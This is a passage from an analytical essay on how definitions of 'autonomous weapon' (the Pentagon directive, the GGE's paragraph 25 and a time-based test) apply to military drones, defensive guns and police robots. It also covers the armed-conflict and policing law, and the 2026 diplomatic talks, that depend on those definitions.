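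Shield AI says the drones will manoeuvre together "without human intervention" but a single operator will control any decision to strike (Breaking Defense, 2026). If the operator picks six radars and the drones only divide the radars among themselves, a person has determined the specific group of targets and the swarm falls outside paragraph 25. If the operator tells the swarm to destroy the air defences in a district and the drones find them, the swarm falls under paragraph 25, unless the software has to wait for a person to approve each target. Nobody has published which of these options the operator will have.

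The Maven Smart System only proposes strikes, which a user then orders. It doesn't meet either official definition as long as it can't launch anything by itself. Under the time-based definition, Maven and the weapon used in the strike could together count as autonomous if users had no time to refuse the strike.

### Bomb robots in Dallas and San Francisco

In August 2026 the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread from armies to police forces. The police robots that have used force were much simpler than these weapons.

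The bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police used against a gunman in July 2016 was not autonomous under any definition in this debate. The gunman had killed five police officers and taken cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the robot's arm, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the charge. The robot sent back pictures, but the officers chose the target and the moment of detonation, and they could have stopped at any point until then.

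San Francisco's 2022 argument over "killer robots" also concerned remote-controlled robots. The police department proposed a policy allowing officers to use robots for deadly force if lives were in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other option. It had no plan to mount guns on the robots, but it wanted to be able to send one in with explosives, as Dallas had. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3, after adding that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself and barred lethal use for the time being.

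The policy's safeguard was approval by a senior officer, who might have been following the incident by radio from another building. A person would have been in full control of the robot, with plenty of time to intervene. None of the definitions covers whether that person knew enough.

### Patrol robots and police drones

The Knightscope K5, the best-known American patrol robot, drives itself around car parks and shopping centres. It senses its surroundings with cameras, laser rangefinders and microphones, and alerts a guard when it detects something unusual. It carries no weapon. New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station from 2023 to 2024, with officers accompanying it.

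A roboticist would call the K5 autonomous, and so would anyone who applied Sinclair's wording to everything the device does, including driving. There is some reason to count driving, since in 2016 a K5 knocked down a toddler at a shopping centre in California, and a guard in a control room could hardly have stopped it in time. But the robot wasn't using force on anyone, so the weapon definitions exclude it.

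Chula Vista, California, started sending police drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many American police departments have since copied the program. A drone takes off from a roof, often reaches the scene before officers do, and streams video to them. Newer models can leave their dock and fly to an address on their own, but a remote pilot is responsible for the flight and can take over. The drones generally carry cameras, lights and loudspeakers. Their video may affect what officers do when they arrive, but the drones themselves apply no force.

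Some police and security drones do apply force. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers. In the United States, the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel offers schools small drones that are stored in boxes on site. If someone reports a gunman, remote pilots fly the drones through the corridors to distract him with sirens and lights, fire pepper rounds at him or ram him. The company aims to reach the gunman within 15 seconds. Florida funded a trial in 2025.

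In both cases a person flies the drone and triggers the weapon. Axon planned the same for the Taser drone it announced in June 2022 and paused within days, after most members of its ethics board resigned. It said that an operator would control the drone remotely and decide whether to fire, and that the drone could disable a shooter in under 60 seconds. The imagined drone, by contrast, shoots the airsoft player while the officer who launched it does nothing. Axon has not disclosed how much the Taser drone's software would have helped the operator aim.

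No police force is publicly known to use a drone that chooses whom to hit. The other features such a drone would need are already sold separately. Emergency drones can fly themselves to an address, and drones in Ukraine can keep a camera locked on a moving target. A manufacturer would still have to add software that chooses the person, and the definitions of "autonomous" depend on that step.

### The verdicts side by side

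The table applies each text to the facts above. Of these judgments, only Kahn's view of LUCAS comes from someone who helped write the texts. "Out of scope" means either that the device isn't a Pentagon weapon, so the directive doesn't govern it, or that the use is outside armed conflict, so paragraph 25 doesn't apply.

| Device | What a person does | Time to intervene | Time-based definition | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 |
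|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | lays and arms it | none | no | exempt | doubtful |
| Phalanx or C-RAM, automatic mode | switches it on, can hold fire | seconds | yes | yes | yes |
| Phalanx or C-RAM, crew clears each engagement | approves | seconds | depends on the time to refuse | arguable | yes |
| Harpy | sets area and signal library | none after launch | yes | yes | yes |
| Ukrainian lock-on drone | marks the target | none once the link fails | no | no | no |
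| LUCAS sent to coordinates | picks the target before launch | up to six hours with a link, none without | no | no | no |
| LUCAS swarm with Hivemind | keeps the strike decision | undisclosed | depends on staffing | no, if every strike needs approval | depends on undisclosed software |
| Maven Smart System | approves each strike | undisclosed | depends on the time to refuse | no | no |
| Dallas bomb robot | steers and detonates | until detonation | no | out of scope | out of scope |
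| K5 patrol robot | answers alerts | no force to stop | no | out of scope | out of scope |
| Emergency-call drone | supervises or flies it | no force to stop | no | out of scope | out of scope |
| School pepper drone | flies and fires it | the pilot makes each shot | no | out of scope | out of scope |
| Axon's proposed Taser drone | flies and fires it | the operator makes each shot | no | out of scope | out of scope |

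The U.S. Department of Defense directive doesn't apply to the five police and security devices, and it would not count any of them as autonomous if it did. It does cover some machines that aren't autonomous weapons, because its stated purpose includes autonomous functions in armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. So LUCAS, a drone that Kahn says isn't an autonomous weapon, would still fall under the directive, but not in the category that gets the most scrutiny.

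### Defensive guns and hurried approvals

Kahn complains that the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have run in autonomous modes for decades without the attention that LUCAS gets. The table partly supports her. The old defensive guns count as autonomous under every definition, but LUCAS, the new drone that alarmed the senators, doesn't meet any of them, at least when it flies to coordinates.

Navies and air-defence crews may not like having their defensive guns classed as autonomous. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but an exception for these guns would have to rest on their purpose, a test that the group did not adopt, according to the United Nations transcript. The directive's approach is better because it classes the guns as autonomous and relaxes the rules for them, while acknowledging that a person does not pick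 the target.

The time-based definition differs most from the other two when a person approves a machine's actions in a hurry. It can count such a machine as autonomous, while the other two exclude any machine that always waits for a person. The review times for Maven and the LUCAS swarm aren't public, so outsiders can't apply the time-based definition to them.

The rule that hurried approvals don't count as human input should not extend to every rushed decision. The pilot of a school drone may have a second to decide whether the boy in the corridor is the gunman or a pupil running away. If no rushed decision counted as input, the drone would become autonomous, and so would an officer's pistol. But the pilot looked for the target and aimed, whereas the Maven user answered a proposal that the software had already made. A pilot who shoots too fast has made a bad human decision, and calling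 the drone autonomous would hide that.

It is harder to say whether a device is autonomous when software helps with aiming. If the school drone's software drew a red box around one person and the pilot only had to press a button, the pilot would be in the same position as the Maven user but would have much less time to decide.

### When the answer depends on mode, software, staffing or place

Under the time-based definition, a C-RAM gun stops counting as autonomous when its crew switches from automatic fire to clearing each engagement, provided the crew has enough time to refuse. It still counts under paragraph 25, because it can still fire alone. The directive could be read either way. It also covers what a weapon "can" do, but only "once activated", and a navy lawyer could argue that a gun on hold hasn't been activated in that sense. For deciding which weapons to buy and test, it is safer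 to classify the gun by what it can do, since a crew under attack can quickly switch back to automatic fire. The relevant fact in investigating a particular death is the gun's mode at the time.

Capability is harder to determine when it depends on software. A LUCAS drone with a camera and a fast enough processor could probably run a program that recognises missile launchers. If that makes it "capable" before anyone has installed the program, nearly every armed drone with a camera falls under paragraph 25. It is more sensible to count only installed software, but then an update can make a drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see on the airframe.

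The December 2025 draft would have had states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but its wording covered only "existing LAWS". A LUCAS sent to coordinates isn't one, so the wording missed the most important update, the one that first makes the drone a LAWS. A state would have to treat that update like the purchase of a new weapon and give it a full legal review.

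The number of operators matters only under the time-based definition. Under the plan for LUCAS, one operator directs a whole swarm, and Newdick notes that keeping a person in the loop can slow the swarm down. An army that wants both speed and careful approval must therefore either pay for more operators, which reduces the savings that made a swarm attractive, or have a person choose the targets before launch. Choosing targets in advance works for buildings but less well for launchers on trucks.

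The time an operator has to intervene depends on where the device is. A LUCAS drone with a satellite link leaves its operator hours to change its course over open desert and possibly none near the target, where the enemy is most likely to jam the link. A few linked drones can relay commands to a whole swarm, but if the enemy shoots those down, the operator can't reach the rest. The manufacturer's brochure gives the intervention time for a working link. Anyone applying the time-based definition should ask for the intervention time under jamming, because that is when a supervisor is most likely to need the veto.

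Whether paragraph 25 applies also depends on where a device is used, because the treaty it belongs to governs armed conflict. If a company let software on its pepper drone pick out the gunman and fire without a pilot, the drone could mistakenly target children in a Florida school faster than any pilot could intervene. Neither of the two official definitions in the table would apply.

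## What the definition changes in the law of armed conflict

The treaties on armed conflict attach no duties to the word "autonomous". An officer who launches a Harpy to hunt radars has the same legal obligations as one who orders an artillery strike, whether or not anyone can call the weapon back. She can meet some of these obligations hours in advance, but others depend on what is happening when the weapon strikes and are hard to meet if nobody can intervene in time.

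### Duties before and during an attack

The main rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but most of the same rules are also in customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, needs little last-minute checking when the target is an air-defence radar, because it will still be a military target tomorrow. A person's status can change suddenly. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at that moment, and a civilian who picks up a rifle loses protection only while taking part in the fighting. Anyone who attacks people therefore has to keep checking their status until the shot.

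Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both can change quickly. Destroying a bridge gives the attacker a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it, and very little once the column has crossed. A drone's camera might detect a school bus on the bridge, but the picture wouldn't show that destroying the bridge has become pointless. A commander can weigh harm against advantage before launch, but her judgment holds only while the facts stay roughly the same.

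Article 57 of the Protocol adds precautions. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They can do most of this beforehand. But Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

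### Cancelling an attack that nobody can stop

Suppose an officer launches a Harpy into an area, and ten minutes later farm workers sit down to lunch beside a radar there. If she had a video feed and a working link, she would see them and might have to call off the attack, but the Harpy has neither. Opponents of such weapons argue that this makes the duty to cancel impossible to perform, and that an army shouldn't be able to escape a duty by buying equipment that prevents it from complying.

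The usual reply is that armies have always used weapons they can't call back. An artillery shell may fly for 40 seconds, no gunner can stop it, and nobody thinks Article 57 outlaws artillery. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law also states the duty less strictly than the treaty does, as doing "everything feasible" to cancel an attack. On this view, attackers comply at launch by limiting what the weapon may hit, where, and for how long, so that little can change before it strikes. The GGE similarly concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

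The reply works well for the shell and badly for a munition that circles all day. What matters is the time between the last moment when anyone could stop the weapon and the moment it strikes. If civilians arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the target area once every five hours on average, so λ is 0.2 per hour. The chance that one arrives is about 0.2% during the shell's 40-second flight, 3% over ten minutes, and 70% over six hours. Doubling the area might double the rate, which would raise the six-hour figure to 91%. Limits on time and area can therefore replace a veto only if they are tight, although the rate here is invented and real traffic comes in bursts.

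The definition in paragraph 25 leaves out weapons when people have determined the specific target or group. Ireland made the same point about this definition in a September debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), objecting that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Panama, Nigeria and Ireland supported it, but the chair's final explanation did not mention time.

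The comparison with artillery has another weakness: a gunner chooses where the shell lands, but the Harpy finds its radar in flight. The officer therefore had to judge the risk to civilians across the whole area, without assessing those around the particular radar it found. If the depot also holds an equally effective munition with a working link, the duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm makes it hard to justify taking a munition without one.

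Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. This fits badly with a possible argument that its duty to cancel an attack never arises if nobody is watching, because nothing "becomes apparent". Accepting that argument would also reward armies for not looking.

Having the weapon cancel the attack by itself is more promising. Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who must cancel an attack, and a munition could turn away if its camera detected people near the radar, which might save the farm workers. However, this works only for changes that the designers anticipated, and the munition still couldn't detect that a bridge had lost its military value. The commander would also have to know how reliably the munition turns away before relying on it.

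So Article 57 does not ban a weapon merely because nobody can stop it, but a commander can lawfully leave it to operate for less time when the surroundings are less stable. The time-based definition counts both the ship's gun and the Harpy as autonomous, even though far more can change during the Harpy's hours in the air than in the seconds before the gun hits a missile.

### Legal reviews and the Pentagon's extra review

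When states review a new weapon under Article 36 of the Protocol, they must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A manufacturer can't avoid this review by calling a drone semi-autonomous. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, which arguably include letting software propose a thousand targets a day, so targeting software such as Maven may need a review even though it can't fire anything. A manufacturer might still have a better chance of avoiding review by arguing that such software isn't a weapon, and a defence ministry could be tempted to buy it like any other computer program.

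Because the review covers "some" circumstances as well as all of them, it can approve a weapon with conditions. Lawyers might approve a defensive gun for the open sea but forbid its automatic mode near a civilian air route. They could limit how long a loitering munition may fly after its last contact with an operator. For a drone whose operator has a veto, they would need to know how long real operators take to stop it and how many drones each will supervise. None of this requires a definition of "autonomous", but it does require someone to measure the intervention time, which a review of only the warhead and guidance system could easily omit.

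The main weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded the GGE in March that these reviews are already a legal obligation, and wanted the group's other safeguards to become legal rules too. But the obligation binds only the Protocol's members. When Turkey accepted the September report, it told the meeting that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript.

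The United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. The label matters here because semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. The exempt defensive guns do not need it either. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

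If the Pentagon replaced its definition with the time-based one, it would probably review fewer weapons. A munition that chooses its own targets but gives its operator a minute to stop each attack currently counts as autonomous and generally needs the senior review, but it would not count under the time-based definition. The defensive guns would still count and would still be exempt. The weapons that would no longer need review depend on an alert operator and a working link for their safety, and the Patriot accidents are a good reason to have a senior official examine that dependence.

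The directive already contains a different kind of time condition. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This resembles the reply about Article 57, since the commander sets the limits at launch and the weapon must stay within them.

### What the GGE report attaches to its characterization

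The GGE adopted its report, dated 4 September 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair summarises what states agreed for the weapons that paragraph 25 covers. The report affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and sets out related prohibitions. It requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures on reducing risks throughout a weapon's life and on responsibility and accountability.

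The prohibitions mostly seem to restate existing law. In the July draft, one of them forbade using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC said this put the old ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final version as restricting systems that cannot comply with the law. A commander who sends a munition over a city for six hours with no idea what it will find would probably break both such a rule and Article 57.

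States made several cuts to the text in the last week. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its scope also narrowed from international law in general to humanitarian law. The organisation blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The chair had removed another paragraph the day before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

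The cuts to design and development matter to anyone who wants people to be able to intervene, because a weapon's design largely determines whether they can. A rule that covers only use can forbid a soldier to launch a badly designed drone, but the state can keep buying such drones. In place of the deleted words about predictability, the chair says the measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. An army could meet this requirement with good training and test data, even if nobody could explain why the software picked a particular target.

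The limits on time and area were in paragraph 36 of the draft, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarised for delegates on 1 September. It listed:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful;
- restrictions on operations, such as their scale, duration and area, the type of target and the number of engagements;
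- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The group urged states to keep all four, and a few days later it did not list any of them among the losses, so they probably survived in some form. Turkey's statement on the last evening mentioned mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier, which also suggests that the third item was still there.

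These measures set limits at launch more than they guarantee a veto. An operator who can deactivate a drone between attacks arguably satisfies the last item, even if she couldn't have prevented any single attack. Even the older wording, "in a timely manner", left each state to decide how many seconds counted as timely.

The report also has little legal force. France and Portugal both stressed during the talks that the text was not a treaty. Turkey went further and recorded that even "must" only reflects obligations that each state already has. If every state reads the report that way, paragraph 25 doesn't change any state's duties yet. It matters because of what a later instrument might attach to it.

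### The Red Cross proposal and the case against new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants that instrument to go beyond existing law. In its August comments on the July draft, it proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The proposal would still allow a weapon that recognises tanks, even with people inside, because its target profile describes the tank.

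It would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, warships and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only because of how people are using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A machine that had learned to attack that bus could strike it when it was carrying civilians again. The restriction addresses such outdated decisions by limiting these weapons to targets whose status rarely changes, such as tanks. Versions of the GGE's draft included the restriction until at least December 2025, but states had removed it by July.

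The legal argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change in a second. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of illegally killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Others object on grounds of human dignity, and their objection would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake.

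Russia opposes new rules most openly. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for more restrictions or prohibitions, that humanitarian law already applies fully, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

The American position differs somewhat from the Russian one, though people often group them together. On 3 September the American delegate said that the draft handled the prohibitions and the regulatory framework well, and that the remaining work was to state the law accurately for countries with different treaty obligations. JURIST reports that at the November conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. So the United States is willing to write rules down, as long as they don't bind it beyond the law it already accepts.

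There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, because its general rules already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a ban on a specific technology can also prohibit uses that would spare civilians. For example, a drone that targets one armed man in a trench may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage would. But under existing law alone, whether a particular use is lawful depends on each army's judgement of its own conduct, usually made in secret. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" to the law. Outsiders with access to a weapon's software can check whether it contains a profile of a human being far more easily than they can check whether a commander expected excessive harm from a particular attack.

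### The conference of November 2026

After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so the support of a majority of its parties wasn't enough.

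The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

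During its new two-year mandate, the GGE will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to discuss the issue would solve nothing. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

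The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Less than two weeks later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for a return to a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as some observers and former military officials suggest. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. The drafters in Geneva must therefore choose between strong rules without the largest arms producers and weaker rules that those producers might accept. Leaving the legal form open until the end makes the choice harder, since a delegation may accept wording in a voluntary framework that it would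 oppose in a treaty.

### A gun and a drone under a time condition

The new instrument could include a time condition in its definition, so that its rules apply only to weapons that nobody can stop in time. Or it could keep paragraph 25 as the definition and add a rule that forbids any attack nobody can stop in time.

The Phalanx in automatic mode can be compared with an imagined drone that patrols a stretch of front line. The drone looks for anyone who appears to be an enemy soldier with a rifle, sends a picture to its operator, and attacks 20 seconds later unless she stops it. She needs 8 seconds to look at the picture and send the stop command.

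| Possible rule | Phalanx in automatic mode | Anti-personnel drone with a 20-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 25 with existing law | covered, lawful if used with care | covered, lawful if used with care |
| Time condition in the definition | covered | not covered |
| Ban on attacks nobody can stop in time | banned | allowed |
| Red Cross proposal | allowed with restrictions | banned |
| Ban on attacks on people that nobody can stop in time | allowed | allowed while the veto works |

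Putting the condition into the definition gives the worst result, because the rules would then exempt the drone just for being slower. An arms company could get the same exemption for other weapons by adding a countdown. A general ban on attacks that nobody can stop in time has a similar flaw, and no navy would accept it.

The condition is more useful as a rule for weapons that target people. The rule would not restrict the Phalanx when it fires at missiles. The drone's manufacturer would have to prove that operators can stop it in practice, and the army would have to limit how many drones each operator watches. The rule is weaker than the Red Cross ban, but a state that rejects the ban might accept it.

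Even then, the veto wouldn't always be enough to meet the duty to cancel. Suppose the soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands 15 seconds after the drone sends its picture. The operator has 5 seconds left but needs 8 to respond, so the drone kills a man who has surrendered. A longer countdown wouldn't help, because the operator still couldn't respond to anything new in the last 8 seconds. An infantryman aiming at the same soldier could still stop himself a fraction of a second before firing.

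The drafters could require the drone to recognise raised hands and break off its attack by itself, but the soldier's life would then depend on software that may never have been trained on examples of people surrendering in the dark or with a wounded arm. They could also require the drone to break off whenever it loses contact with the operator, which would protect people from a drone that nobody can stop. Armies would resist this, because jamming is a large part of why they want drones that can finish an attack alone.

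## What the definition changes in the law of policing

Unlike soldiers, police may use force on someone only because of what that person is doing at the time, and nobody can judge that hours in advance. Letting a police drone fire by itself is therefore harder to justify than letting a military drone do it, and the definitions from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are not much help for policing.

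### Definitions written for soldiers

The Geneva talks leave out policing, and Human Rights Watch (2025) complained that they had focused narrowly on international humanitarian law. It prefers the UN General Assembly because it gives more room to human rights and because at least two dozen states outside the CCW attended a meeting there on these weapons in May 2025. At that meeting, Human Rights Watch handed out a longer report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which proposes a treaty that would also cover policing. The treaty's general duty would be to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", regardless of the device used.

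The words "loss of life" in paragraph 25 also fit policing poorly, because Tasers and pepper spray are meant to stop people without killing them, though some die anyway. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. Varella reported that critics of the word "lethal" in the Geneva talks objected that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The objection is stronger for a Taser than for a missile, because whether a Taser shock kills can depend on the victim's health.

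Some police robots may use no weapon. Joh imagines a self-driving police vehicle that briefly detains someone who seems suspicious so that an officer miles away can question him. If the vehicle picks the wrong man, he loses his freedom without any person having decided to detain him. Alexander Blanchard, in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023), blames the neglect of such cases on a "killing paradigm", in which people in the debate treat death as the standard harm and understand every other harm by comparison with it. He wants more research on other losses, such as the loss of freedom from domination. He also criticises journalists who treated San Francisco's remote-controlled bomb robots as autonomous weapons, because remote-controlled and autonomous weapons raise different social, ethical and legal questions. Both criticisms are right, and a definition for policing should cover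 force and restraint whether or not anyone might die.

Paragraph 25 also excludes a weapon when people have determined the specific target, and the corrected time-based definition has a similar exception. This makes some sense in war, where choosing a lawful target settles much of the legal question. But suppose a police officer marks a man on her screen and tells a drone to fire its Taser if he pulls a knife. She has chosen the person, but the drone's software determines whether he is holding a knife and whether he is attacking anyone with it, and the lawfulness of the shot depends on those facts. For police devices, human input should count only if a person has judged the threat as well as chosen the suspect.

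### What an officer has to judge

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. The principles aren't a treaty, but lawyers widely accept them as an authoritative statement of the law, according to the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) by Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings.

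The table follows an encounter from beginning to end. The last column is a judgement about what a person has to contribute, not part of the principles.

| What the principles require | When someone can decide it | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Supply equipment that allows less force | months before | choosing it, with plenty of time |
| Try non-violent means first | on meeting the suspect | persuading and negotiating |
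| Fire only against a grave threat, when milder means won't do | in the last seconds | judging what the suspect is about to do |
| Identify oneself, warn, and leave time to obey | just before firing | judging whether the suspect understood |
| Keep force in proportion and limit injury | before and during the use of force | responding to changes |
| Get medical help and report the incident | afterwards | most of it |

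The third row is the hardest to automate. Police may use firearms to defend themselves or others against "the imminent threat of death or serious injury", and in a few related situations, such as arresting someone who poses such a danger and resists. They may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Heyns explains that an imminent threat is "a matter of seconds, not hours".

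This leaves a remote supervisor very little time. Suppose a man in a car park is holding a gun at his side. He raises it towards a bystander and could fire within two seconds. The drone's supervisor needs eight seconds to understand the scene and send a command, so if she waits until the threat is imminent, her command arrives six seconds late. If she sends it while the gun is still at his side, she may be ordering force against someone who isn't yet about to hurt anybody. She could instead give the drone a standing order to fire if he raises the gun, but then the drone would be judging the threat. The reaction-time experiments suggest that an officer standing nearby with her weapon drawn might respond in well under a second. The difficulty comes from supervising at a distance, and giving the decision to software is only one way to deal with it.

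In war, limits set before launch partly make up for the lack of a human veto, and they would also help with a police drone. A department could keep the drone away from schools or bar it from firing at anyone running away. But nobody can establish through limits set at launch that a particular person is about to kill someone.

Heyns divides necessity into three questions: whether potentially lethal force is avoidable, how much force the situation requires, and whether the person is an immediate threat. Proportionality then limits even necessary force, so police may not kill a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if shooting is the only way to catch him. Software could apply part of this limit quite reliably. A programmer can forbid the drone to fire merely to protect property, and it won't break that rule out of frustration, as an officer might. Identifying a thief who does endanger somebody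 is much harder for software.

The warning rule also has a time condition, but it concerns the suspect's time. An officer must warn "with sufficient time for the warning to be observed", unless this would put officers or other people at undue risk or would be pointless. Using a robot removes most of the risk to officers, so the robot should have to warn more often than a human does. A long warning also gives the supervisor time to stop the robot, so the robot may no longer be autonomous under the time-based definition. But a suspect who is deaf, drunk or doesn't speak the language might not understand the order, and a robot that counts a failure to obey as defiance would then use force on them.

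Another safeguard depends on a person carrying out the order. The principles protect officers who refuse to use unlawful force, and an officer who knew that an order was manifestly unlawful and had "a reasonable opportunity to refuse" cannot use obedience as a defence. If a police chief orders twenty officers to fire on a peaceful march, some of them may refuse, whereas twenty drones sent in their place will fire unless someone has programmed them not to or an operator stops them.

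### Heyns and Human Rights Watch against autonomous police weapons

By 2016 Heyns had concluded that fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons without meaningful human control, should have no role in law enforcement. He thought the case against them was stronger in policing than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect, which soldiers don't owe to the enemy. Human rights law also requires judgements that call for more personal involvement than those a soldier makes in combat. He was concerned about injury and dignity as well as death.

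Heyns accepted machines that extend what a person can do, as long as the person keeps meaningful control. He thought that a person using such a machine must meet a higher standard, because she has more control over the force. An officer who can zoom in on a suspect's hands from a safe distance has less excuse for mistaking a phone for a gun than one who glimpses it in a dark stairwell.

Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion by applying each test in turn. To judge necessity, it argues, a machine would have to interpret tone of voice, facial expressions and other clues to someone's intentions. The suspect may also behave differently in front of a robot, perhaps freezing or panicking, and the robot may misclassify this as a threat. To judge proportionality, a machine would have to weigh factors that can't be quantified. And it couldn't ensure that force is the last resort, because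 it couldn't defuse a standoff by appealing to someone's reason and emotions.

These arguments aren't equally strong. The organisation considers it unlikely that machines will ever interpret people as well as people do, which is a risky prediction given how fast AI has improved. It also compares machines with an officer who does the job well. Heyns cites an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide, lawfully or unlawfully, in 2011, about one in 25 violent deaths. A machine that read faces badly but never fired out of anger might do better than some of the officers responsible for those deaths.

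The point about panic is stronger, because it depends on how people react to robots and not only on how capable the robots are. People who fear an officer can at least guess what will calm her, but few know which movements a patrol robot's software will classify as an attack. A manufacturer that published a list of those movements would help criminals avoid them.

Crowds make all these judgements harder. Protesters may wear gas masks, carry mock weapons as part of their message, or push and shove without being violent. One violent person also doesn't make the whole march violent. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". As Human Rights Watch quotes it, the statement concerns systems that, once deployed, can use lethal force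 on participants without "meaningful human intervention".

That wording is closer to the time-based definition than anything in paragraph 25. An operator with half a second to stop a shot can hardly intervene meaningfully, so a weapon that allows only that long would probably count. But the statement covers only lethal force, so a drone that sprayed a crowd with tear gas might fall outside it. Heyns and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, had proposed a broader rule in February 2016, that officials at assemblies should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Their wording makes no exception for less-lethal weapons.

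### Split-second judgements in American law

In the United States, two Supreme Court cases set the main rules on police force. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer shot a fleeing 15-year-old burglary suspect who appeared to be unarmed. The Court held that police may not kill a suspect to prevent his escape unless they have good reason to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

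*Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned a diabetic man who hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car the man was in, and the man was injured in the encounter that followed. The Court held that judges must ask whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight. They must allow for the fact that police "are often forced to make split-second judgments".

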